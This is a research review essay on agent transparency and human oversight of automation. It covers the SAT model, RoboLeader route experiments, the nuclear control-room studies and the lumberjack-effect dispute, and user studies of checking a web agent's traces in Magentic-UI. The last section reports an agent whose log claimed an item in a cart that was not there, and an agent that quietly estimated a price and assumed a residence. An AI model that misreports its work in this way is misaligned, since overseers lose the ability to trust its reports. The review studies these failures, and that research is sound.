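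### The three levels of the SAT model

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the model behind most of these experiments, which is usually called SAT. The model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and lists what an operator needs to know about the agent at each one. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasons, including limits such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

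The messages below are adapted from examples in one of the experiments, as quoted by Bhaskara (2017) in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The agent proposes sending a drone called Hawk and a vehicle called Panther to look for a man.

| Level | What the message adds | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and action | Plan A: Hawk and Panther search for the man. |
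| 2 | Reasons | Hawk is the fastest drone. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both search well in poor visibility. |
| 3 | Prediction | Hawk should arrive first. Panther should move quickly along the base road. |
| 3 | Uncertainty | The search time is uncertain. The plan assumes a quick find. |

Suppose a patrol has just told the operator that the base road is blocked. With only the level 1 message, she has to work out which way Panther will go. The reasons don't help because they don't mention the road, but the prediction does, so she can see that the plan depends on a road she knows is blocked. If she has learned instead that the man is hiding, the last message shows her which assumption to doubt.

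In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues thought a display could skip a level. An operator in a hurry might need the proposed action and its likely outcome but not the reasons.

They also warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, its operator should trust it less. They wanted operators to accept the agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An operator can fail at this by rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice, or rejecting bad advice and replacing it with something no better.

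### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Participants received four intelligence messages before the mission, two of them relevant, and then accepted Plan A or switched to Plan B.

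Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and marked them by making the matching wedge and vehicle icon transparent.

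In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made the agent's recommendation, Plan A, the wrong choice. A participant who always accepted Plan A without reading anything would therefore choose correctly in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. The agent would get the same score with nobody checking it, so an operator adds value only by scoring higher.

Bhaskara gives the rates at which participants accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. The last column combines the two, counting five good plans for every three bad ones:

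| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

When participants saw only the agent's plan, they gained less than half a mission out of eight compared with accepting the plan automatically. The gain rose to about 1.4 missions when they also saw the agent's reasons, and to 1.9 when they saw its uncertainties too.

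Showing the agent's reasons helped operators both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing its uncertainties helped almost only with rejecting bad plans, since the rise in correct acceptances from 87% to 89% was not significant. This is encouraging, because if the warnings had merely made operators more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the good plans too.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plainest one. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change. The researchers had expected this because the facts the agent displayed were always accurate.

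*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed display. The simplest version included reasons, the next added predictions, and the fullest also added uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the fullest version, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took significantly longer to decide. The results support showing uncertainty but offer no evidence about the effect of showing reasons, because every display included them.

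Participants in this follow-up performed best with the fullest of the three displays but, according to Bhaskara's account of an early report, rated it the least usable. That report gave too few statistics to tell whether the difference in ratings was more than chance.

The more recent *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that higher transparency made people quicker to decide, less burdened and more accurate in their use of an automated adviser. Feedback meant to calibrate participants' trust did not improve accuracy. Transparency improved accuracy in all three experiments, but it left decision times unchanged in one, lengthened them in another and shortened them in this one.

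### RoboLeader: one reason helped, and a further detail undid it

RoboLeader is an intermediary agent between an operator and a group of robots. In earlier studies, it reduced operators' workload and improved their performance. But Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues recount that when researchers gave it a high level of autonomy, operators tended to go along with its mistakes. This complacency gave the laboratory a reason to test whether explanations would get operators to check the agent's decisions again.

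Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran two experiments in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment. They also had to answer messages from command and watch for threats. From time to time RoboLeader recommended a different route, and participants decided whether to take it. Each participant got one of three kinds of message:

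- A bare notice: "Change to convoy path recommended."
- The notice and a reason, such as dense fog in the area.
- The notice, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

The researchers measured complacency mainly by counting how often people accepted a recommendation that was wrong.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Those who got a reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who got only the notice. Those who also saw the age of the report accepted more wrong recommendations than those who got the reason alone, and did not differ significantly from those who got no reason.

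People turned down about as many good recommendations with the agent's reason as without it, so the reason did not make them reject recommendations indiscriminately. According to Bhaskara, the overall rate of correct choices was only marginally higher with the reason. Neither decision time nor workload changed significantly.

Wright and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the extra detail. Participants could not tell from the message whether fog reported an hour ago had since lifted or thickened. People who couldn't interpret the figure may have left the judgement to RoboLeader. Alternatively, one more item may have been too much to read while they were watching for threats. Testing an equally long but unambiguous detail would have separated these explanations.

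In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency overall. The results may have differed because people use an agent's reasons mainly to fill gaps in their own information. In the first experiment, which described only one route, "dense fog" was an important clue about why to leave it, but participants in the second could compare the routes themselves.

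The second experiment also suggested that the effect of giving reasons depends on a person's tendency to be complacent, which a questionnaire measured beforehand. With the bare notice, high and low scorers did about equally well. When RoboLeader gave reasons, the low scorers did better than the high scorers. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues write that the reasons seemed to hurt the complacent group more than they helped anyone.

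This finding should be replicated before designers rely on it. The researchers also grouped participants by spatial ability, attentional control and working memory, and each additional grouping made it more likely that a difference would appear by chance.

An earlier pair of route-planning experiments by the same group also had mixed results. In the second, participants directed soldiers and a robot to a destination using as little fuel and battery power as possible. Bhaskara reports that they used the most fuel when the display showed only colour-coded routes, less when it also gave predictions and reasons, and least when it gave reasons without predictions. Battery use did not follow this pattern, and the displays made no difference to resource use in the first experiment.

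### Keeping track of a robot mule

The laboratory also studied a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and chooses its own actions, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle. Participants watched the robot and answered questions about it but did not approve or correct its decisions, so the experiments measured their awareness but did not test whether the squad performed better.

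Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups. The first group saw the robot's current status. The second also saw which parts of the terrain would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus its projected status and uncertainties. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the robot. Only the second group came to trust it more during the experiment. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015) also reports no gain in awareness among people supervising a robot in simulated urban streets, although the display did help them calibrate their trust.

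A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues did find a gain. Each participant used all four versions of the display, so people were compared with themselves, which makes small differences easier to detect. Showing the robot's predictions helped most, improving people's ability to foresee what the robot would do and their understanding of why it acted as it did. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further improvement.

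Surprisingly, reasons alone did not significantly improve understanding over a plain status display. Level 3 information (predictions) produced the improvement that, on a simple reading of SAT, should come from level 2 information (reasons). Perhaps a prediction makes a reason easier to understand. An icon showing that the robot is prioritizing its resources may mean little until the operator also sees that the robot predicts it will run short of them.

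### More information means more to read

In 2014, Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase operators' workload by giving them more to process. Most later experiments have not found this. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that workload rose in only two. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on displays that showed more information. In the other, participants rated the task more demanding, mostly on a scale for physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the amount of text.

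One reason may be that a good display also saves effort. An operator who can see a vehicle's speed and fuel next to the recommendation does not have to look them up and remember them. The tests may also have been too easy. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had yet checked whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), puts the trade-off in mathematical terms. An explanation is treated as a compressed version of the facts. Let *X* be the situation in full detail, *Z* the explanation and *Y* what the person needs to know. In their experiments, *Y* was the score that an agent assigns to a situation when it decides what to do. The best explanation is the one that makes this quantity as large as possible:

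*I(Y;Z)* − *β* × *I(X;Z)*

The first term is the number of bits of useful information in the explanation. The second is the total number of bits of detail it contains, and *β* sets how heavily that detail counts against the explanation.

Suppose a vehicle may meet eight equally likely types of ground, four of which it can cross. An explanation that names the exact type contains 3 bits of detail, but only 1 bit is useful to an operator who just needs to know whether the vehicle can cross. If *β* is 0.2, this explanation scores 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Saying only "can cross" or "cannot cross" gives the same useful bit with 1 bit of detail, so it scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If the operator is so busy that *β* is above 1, even this short message scores below zero and is worse than saying nothing.

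Sanneman and colleagues then tested whether these quantities relate to what people experience. In both of their tasks, more complex explanations were associated with higher workload. Explanations that predicted the agent's scores more accurately were associated with better understanding on one measure in both tasks, and on a second measure in only one task. They suspect that the graphics in the other task were too complicated.

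The formula helps in deciding what to leave out of a display, but it isn't enough to design one, because it counts bits and doesn't account for how hard the layout is to read. It also doesn't explain the RoboLeader result very well. Showing the age of a report made people's checking worse, even though that information is short and ought to be relevant.

### Good reasons for bad advice

Participants in the two-plan experiment accepted fewer wrong plans when they were given explanations, although a fluent explanation might have persuaded them to follow advice they would otherwise have questioned. They accepted 45% of the wrong plans when they saw only the plan, 33% when they also saw reasons and 19% when they saw uncertainties too. In the first RoboLeader experiment, giving participants a reason also reduced wrong acceptances.

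However, the agent's mistakes in the two-plan experiment were unusually easy to catch. Everything it displayed was true, but it overlooked something that the participant had just read in an intelligence message, so people could catch the error by comparing two sets of accurate facts. It would be much harder to catch an agent that misreads a map and then confidently describes the wrong terrain, or a software agent whose long trace itself contains an error.

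Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked participants to avoid collisions at sea with the help of an imperfect decision aid. Those who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more often and performed better, but this does not necessarily mean they became better at judging the advice. In the two-plan experiment, for example, someone who would get 55% of the missions right alone could reach 62.5% by accepting Plan A every time. Researchers can tell whether people are checking the advice only by measuring performance separately for good and bad advice.

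Trust ratings are even less informative. In the two-plan experiment, trust in the agent's suggestions rose as people's judgement improved. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the participants who accepted the fewest wrong recommendations reported the least trust. Adding the age of the report to RoboLeader's messages raised trust but made participants worse at checking the recommendations, so a designer who chose the messages that maximised trust would have chosen one of the worse versions.

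Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, interpret the rise in trust more favourably, arguing that operators find an imperfect agent useful if it gives them enough information to know its limits. This interpretation fits the two-plan experiment, where operators also made better decisions, but higher reported trust alone is not enough to support it.

### Was it the information or the way it was displayed?

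In all 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, the more transparent displays kept what the plainer ones showed and added to it. The fullest display therefore had a different kind of information from the plainest, more information in total, and usually more text, icons or colours. If people decide better with it, the cause could be the information about uncertainty or just an extra prompt to look again.

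The laboratory's own experiments also differed in what information they showed at the top level of transparency. The two-plan experiment showed uncertainty, the robot mule experiments added predictions first and then uncertainty, and the RoboLeader experiments showed the age of a report. When one study finds that "high transparency" helps and another finds that it hurts, they may be testing different information under the same name.

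Layout could explain the conflicting response times in the two-plan experiments. The original put much of its information on the map and in a chart. The follow-up, which slowed people down, moved it to a separate area below the map and relied mostly on text and sliding scales. But the follow-up also compared different levels of information, so layout is only one possible explanation.

Chen and colleagues had recommended building information into the map from the start. In one design they describe, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and it fades if the vehicle lacks the right equipment. The operator can then see why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. They also advised against relying on numerical probabilities, which people interpret poorly. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks slight, but the same change written as odds goes from 19 to 1 up to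 99 to 1.

Experiments that present the same facts in different layouts would help, as would experiments that leave out a level, for instance by giving people an action and its predicted outcome without the reasons. Chen and colleagues had suggested that this combination might be enough under time pressure, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that the suggestion was still untested.

### What the reviews found

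Bhaskara's review covers five papers, most of them from the research described above. Showing operators the agent's reasons generally improved performance. Adding more information did not reliably improve it further and sometimes made it worse, though the two-plan experiment was the main exception. The results for trust and usability contradicted each other.

The larger review by van de Merwe and colleagues is more positive. It groups the experiments by what people had to do. In six, they responded to an agent's proposals; in five, they supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary; and in six, they only monitored it. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency shows promise for improving awareness and performance in the first two kinds of work, without adding to workload. The evidence is weaker for monitoring alone.

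The reviewers acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, typically students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some of the less favourable results came from professional operators. The review describes which effects each experiment found but does not calculate their average size. It also excludes technical reports, where unsuccessful experiments may be more common.

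A meta-analysis gives less reason for optimism. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, part of a 2023 doctoral project, Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of task performance from ten studies. The result did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average. Rajabiyazdi went further in a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, saying there was "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". Even in similar settings, different ways of implementing transparency had led to contradictory results.

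Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning system to decide when equipment needed maintenance. Showing them the rationale for its output did not measurably improve their decisions or their reliance on it. With so few participants, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The two larger reviews conflict less than they seem to. A review can fail to demonstrate an average benefit without showing that none exists, and an average means little if some displays help and others do harm. The most defensible reading is that a reason helps when it tells operators something they can use and could not easily have seen for themselves. This would explain the gains in the two-plan experiment and the first RoboLeader experiment, and the lack of a gain when participants could see both routes. But this explanation was fitted to the results afterwards, so it would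 need to be tested separately.

### Advising is only part of teamwork

In the two-plan and RoboLeader experiments, the agent recommends a course of action but does nothing until the person agrees. This rules out most of the problems in Blocks World. It is also narrower than full mixed initiative, in which the agent might send Panther down the road while the operator is still reading.

The choice was also simpler than most real ones. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right, so a participant who spotted the problem already had the solution. An operator in the field may correctly reject a plan and then come up with a worse one. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that each trial was a "frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the ones before, whereas a real team's decisions affect the situations it faces later.

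An experiment by Schmitt, Roth and colleagues, in *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, comes closer to mixed initiative. They applied the SAT model to an assistant that could intervene while a person planned a mission for several vehicles. Awareness and performance were higher with the more transparent design, and trust did not measurably change. This suggests the benefits can extend beyond simple advice, although the person was still planning a mission, not keeping up with an agent carrying one out.

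Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues have since extended the model so that the person also shares goals, reasons and expectations with the agent, and the agent shows which responsibilities it treats as the person's. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then look at its new plan, or she can propose sending a drone and have the agent work out the consequences.

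Either way, the operator makes the final decision. This lets the operator direct the agent and gives the agent a chance to learn what the operator knows. In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues still left the effect of this two-way communication on team performance to future experiments.

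## Nuclear control rooms: tests with licensed operators

Nuclear plant operators hold a licence, work in crews and know their plant well, unlike the students in many transparency experiments. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, these operators deal with realistic faults in a full-scale simulator. In separate experiments, researchers there varied how much the automation did and how much of its activity the operators could see.

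### The lumberjack effect

The experiments on the amount of automation led to a dispute over the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it did a larger share of the same work, or if it also took over a later stage, such as deciding as well as analysing. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

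| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The method was rough because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The researchers ranked only statistically significant differences and treated the rest as ties, so a small experiment that missed a real effect counted as finding no effect. They also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. The awareness result therefore partly reflects performance when the automation is wrong.

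The penalty grew when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In a control room, "pressure is falling because a relief valve is stuck open" would be analysis, and "shut the backup valve" would be a choice of action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers attribute this to people keeping better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. But only two of the six experiments tested a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks.

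The researchers also checked whether display type or participants' expertise changed the trade-off. Neither seemed to, but only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and the researchers warned that they had too little data to rule out a benefit from better displays.

### Automating the procedures

Nuclear operators traditionally work from procedures printed on paper. A computerised system can display the steps, track which step the operator is on and carry out some of the steps itself. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed two experiments from 2002 that compared different degrees of this automation.

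One test took place in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but did not measurably affect workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, which Jamieson and Skraaning mention as a possible reason for the missing effects. Their summary table nevertheless lists the participants as licensed operators.

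The Halden experiment used crews of licensed operators. They tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automated support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. More automation did not measurably change their workload or how well they handled the fault. Their situation awareness scores went up, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which Jamieson and Skraaning counted as support for the effect.

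Jamieson and Skraaning also looked back at a 2009 experiment with much more ambitious automation, which took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power while operators stepped in to deal with failures. They searched the data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases among 144 observations. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

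Jamieson had reported a less positive result in a 2011 talk on what seems to be the same start-up automation. The slides appear in a collection by Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*. Overall task performance was no different with the automation than without it, but operators became worse at detection, which is some evidence that the automation can hurt professionals in part of their work.

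### Do the laboratory results apply to professionals?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed, besides their own data, the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. These experiments did not consistently show that automation improved routine work, and the three that measured situation awareness found no loss of it.

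But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, had a result for performance after a complete breakdown, and it found no effect. Another, with airline pilots, appears in the meta-analysis's table only as a case where automation helped, although the meta-analysis elsewhere cites the same experiment as an example of people doing worse when automation fails. The evidence from professionals was therefore too thin to establish or reject the trade-off.

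Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that "degree of automation" may not be a usable measure in a real plant. For an experiment in 1998, specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how often and how long the automatic devices were active, and how much operators did by hand. They found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. They add that several airlines tried to define strict levels of automation for their pilots and gave up, because pilots can combine the autopilot and other automatic functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

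This is a good reason not to tell designers that a plant should be at "level 5", but it doesn't refute the lumberjack effect in an experiment where one version of the system clearly does everything another does and more.

### Which of the objections hold

In an article on the Halden procedure experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

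Their most damaging objection is that the failure at Halden was the wrong kind to test the lumberjack effect, which concerns people who have relied on automation that then stops working or makes a mistake. At Halden a valve failed, while the procedure system kept running. A more capable procedure system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To test the effect, the procedure system itself would have to fail or make a mistake.

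This objection largely holds, though it depends on a narrow definition of failure. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed, but with false sensor data, outside the planned conditions, or without detecting a failed component. The 737 MAX software failed in this way. If the Halden procedure system had continued its test without detecting the stuck valve, that could also count as a systemic failure. But the experiment would still not show how operators cope when the system gives them a wrong instruction.

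The objection about situation awareness also holds. The Halden questionnaire asked operators how important various plant readings were in the current situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire by pointing out that its scores had varied with the scenario and that it had worked well in another experiment. These results suggest that it measures something real, but not that it measures awareness of what the plant is doing now.

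Wickens and colleagues also rightly questioned whether eight crews in each condition were enough. If each crew contributed one score per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two versions larger than one standard deviation, which is above the usual threshold for a large effect. It could easily have missed a moderate penalty.

I give less weight to their complaint that Jamieson and Skraaning played down the operators' own reports. Those reports deserve attention, but an operator can feel less involved and still handle a fault well.

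The remaining objection is correct that the study had no measure of routine performance, but this matters less because researchers can look for a penalty after failures without also measuring the benefit beforehand. The objection does reveal some confusion about what the experiment measured. Jamieson and Skraaning listed its performance result under routine work in their 2018 table, but the later article treated it as performance after a failure.

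In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusions. They have good reason to warn designers that nobody has clearly shown the trade-off in complex workplaces, but their experiments do not show that it is absent there.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

The Halden researchers also tested visibility directly in three simulator experiments with licensed crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019).

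Two of them dealt with the many small automatic devices in a plant. A controller keeps a value such as temperature or pressure steady, an interlock blocks unsafe actions, and an automatic program switches a group of components on or off in sequence. Suppose a tank starts to leak and a controller lets in more water to keep the level steady. An operator who watches only the level will see nothing wrong. The autopilots Norman described hid faults in much the same way. If the display also shows that the controller is adding more water than usual, the operator has a reason to look for a leak.

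Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that making these devices visible improved human performance. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe what appear to be the same two experiments, but their results suggest a less consistent benefit. Operators faced two types of automation malfunction, either with graphics and verbal messages about the automation's activity or with a display that left them to infer it. The experiments measured how well the operators and the automation performed together. The extra information had no clear effect in the first experiment, which revealed changes that the display needed, but it had a clear effect in the second. How a display presents the information may therefore matter as much as whether it includes it.

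The third experiment involved an agent that took over whole procedures and had displays of its own. Here Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefit. The agent was probably the start-up automation from Jamieson's 2011 talk, which shows what operators saw:

1. A circular chart divided the start-up into sectors and showed how far the plant had got and what the agent planned next.
2. A second area gave the current step in detail, along with any alarms.
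3. If a problem arose, the agent paused and held the plant in its current state.
4. The operator solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

The operators liked the overview and found it helped them predict what would happen. The displays also raised their trust in the automation. But the operators were unsure what to do when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it. In coactive design terms, the displays gave them observability and some predictability but little directability. Jamieson had similarly said in the talk that designers who treat automation as a machine try to make it visible, while those who treat it as a teammate also need to make it directable.

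That is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the experiments did not test it. The agent also did much more than a controller does, and its displays were new to the operators. Testing a version with the same displays and more ways to intervene would have shown whether the operators' lack of control was the problem.

Some engineers call technology "transparent" when it works so smoothly that its users never notice it, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means here. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point to emails between the developers of the 737 MAX and the regulator as evidence that MCAS was deliberately transparent in the engineers' sense. They recommend a different word, "apparency", for automation whose workings the operator can see. They also consider the evidence for the Army's SAT model too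 inconsistent to treat the model as validated.

### What licensed operators add

Trained operators can often work out what a hidden device is doing from its effects on the plant, while students who learned the task an hour ago usually can't. Extra information about the automation should therefore help professionals less, so the benefit in the component experiments is more impressive than a similar result with students would be.

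Crews could also make hidden automation less harmful, because one member may notice what another has missed. Laboratory experiments with one person at a screen cannot test this. But researchers studying a crew may miss one operator's confusion if a colleague corrects the mistake before it affects the score.

The operators in the start-up experiment were experienced at running a plant but new to working with this kind of agent, because they had never used automation that took active control of the whole plant. Their familiar displays and years of practice may have helped them understand the reactor without helping them predict what the agent would do when it paused.

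The drawbacks of realism are small samples, because licensed crews are scarce, and noise, because realistic scenarios differ from each other in many ways. Small effects are therefore easier to detect in student experiments, but simulator experiments are better at showing whether an effect is large enough to matter in a control room.

### Amount, visibility or expertise?

The laboratory and nuclear experiments differed in who took part, whether they worked in crews, what the automation did and what failed, as well as in the amount of automation, the apparent subject of the dispute. The difference in results therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. Expertise may well protect operators from the lumberjack effect, but showing this would require giving experts and novices the same automation and the same failure, which neither side of the dispute did.

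The component experiments provide more direct evidence on visibility. Researchers changed what licensed operators could see of the automation, and at least once the operators and the automation performed clearly better together as a result. Hidden activity can therefore hurt experts too, even when the amount of automation stays the same. The agent experiment suggests that a display may not help as much when automation runs a whole procedure.

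Halden's newer studies focus on systemic failures, including cases where the automation hides a fault, or fails to detect one and keeps pursuing its goal. In his 2024 talk, Skraaning said that the studies would also test ways to help operators cope. Each operator works alone with a simulated small reactor, so the studies will not show whether a colleague would have caught the problem.

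## Web-browsing agents: can people find errors in a record of the agent's steps?

Someone who uses an AI agent for a task on the web also works alone, without a control-room operator's training. The agent clicks through pages and fills in forms, often for several minutes, while the person does something else. The person then has to decide whether to accept the result, and the main evidence is the trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots.

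### How Magentic-UI shares the work

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that lets a person and a web agent share a task. A program called the orchestrator, which runs on a large language model, draws up a plan and gives each step to a specialised agent, such as one that operates the browser. It can also give a step to the person. In one of their examples, an employee uses it to book a shuttle to work:

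1. She types the request, and Magentic-UI drafts a plan in plain English. She corrects the booking link, specifies the pick-up spot and accepts the plan. The agent does not start on it until she does.
2. The agent opens the booking site. She can watch its browser live, next to a written description of each action.
3. She wants a different seat, so she interrupts, clicks on one in the agent's browser and lets the agent continue.
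4. The agent asks her to enter her payment details and approve the booking.
5. While it works, she starts a second task, a summary of new papers in her field.
6. Magentic-UI reports that it has finished. She goes through the trace to check that it booked the right shuttle.

In coactive design terms, the plan gives her predictability, the trace observability and the shared browser directability.

The approval request in step 4 comes from a filter that checks every action. Developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file counts as irreversible and always needs approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so another language model classifies each click. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt people as little as possible, but they had no objective measure of when an interruption is worthwhile.

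The employee could correct the seat in step 3 because she was watching. If she had been reading about the new papers, she would have depended on the check in step 6.

### Errors that people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, these were the results:

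| Task | Attempts the team got wrong | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that was not in the cart |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's price it could not find |

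The participant who got the pizza task wrong had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. Reading it more carefully would not have helped, because it was wrong.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent estimated the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues scored generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

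Participants sometimes noticed a flaw and accepted it. One saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

The study tested only one display and had no group working without an agent, so it cannot show how much of the trouble came from the trace. The participants were also new to the system and had three tasks to watch. Still, the study shows that people can miss consequential errors even with a full trace and a live view of the browser.

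### Three shorter displays

Participants had found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. A citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged answers that Magentic-UI had produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand.

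| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. If the flowchart and the specification were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 14% of the time. Each display also came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks.

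When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. The flowchart, which emphasised the process most, helped them least in finding errors. But some participants felt lost without the process. Participants went back to the original trace eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the citation display. On average, they liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking.

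### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in one display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5.

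The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread:

*g* = (1 − 3/(4*d* − 1)) × (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and *d* is the number of measurements minus two. The first bracket corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects. When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the gap is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

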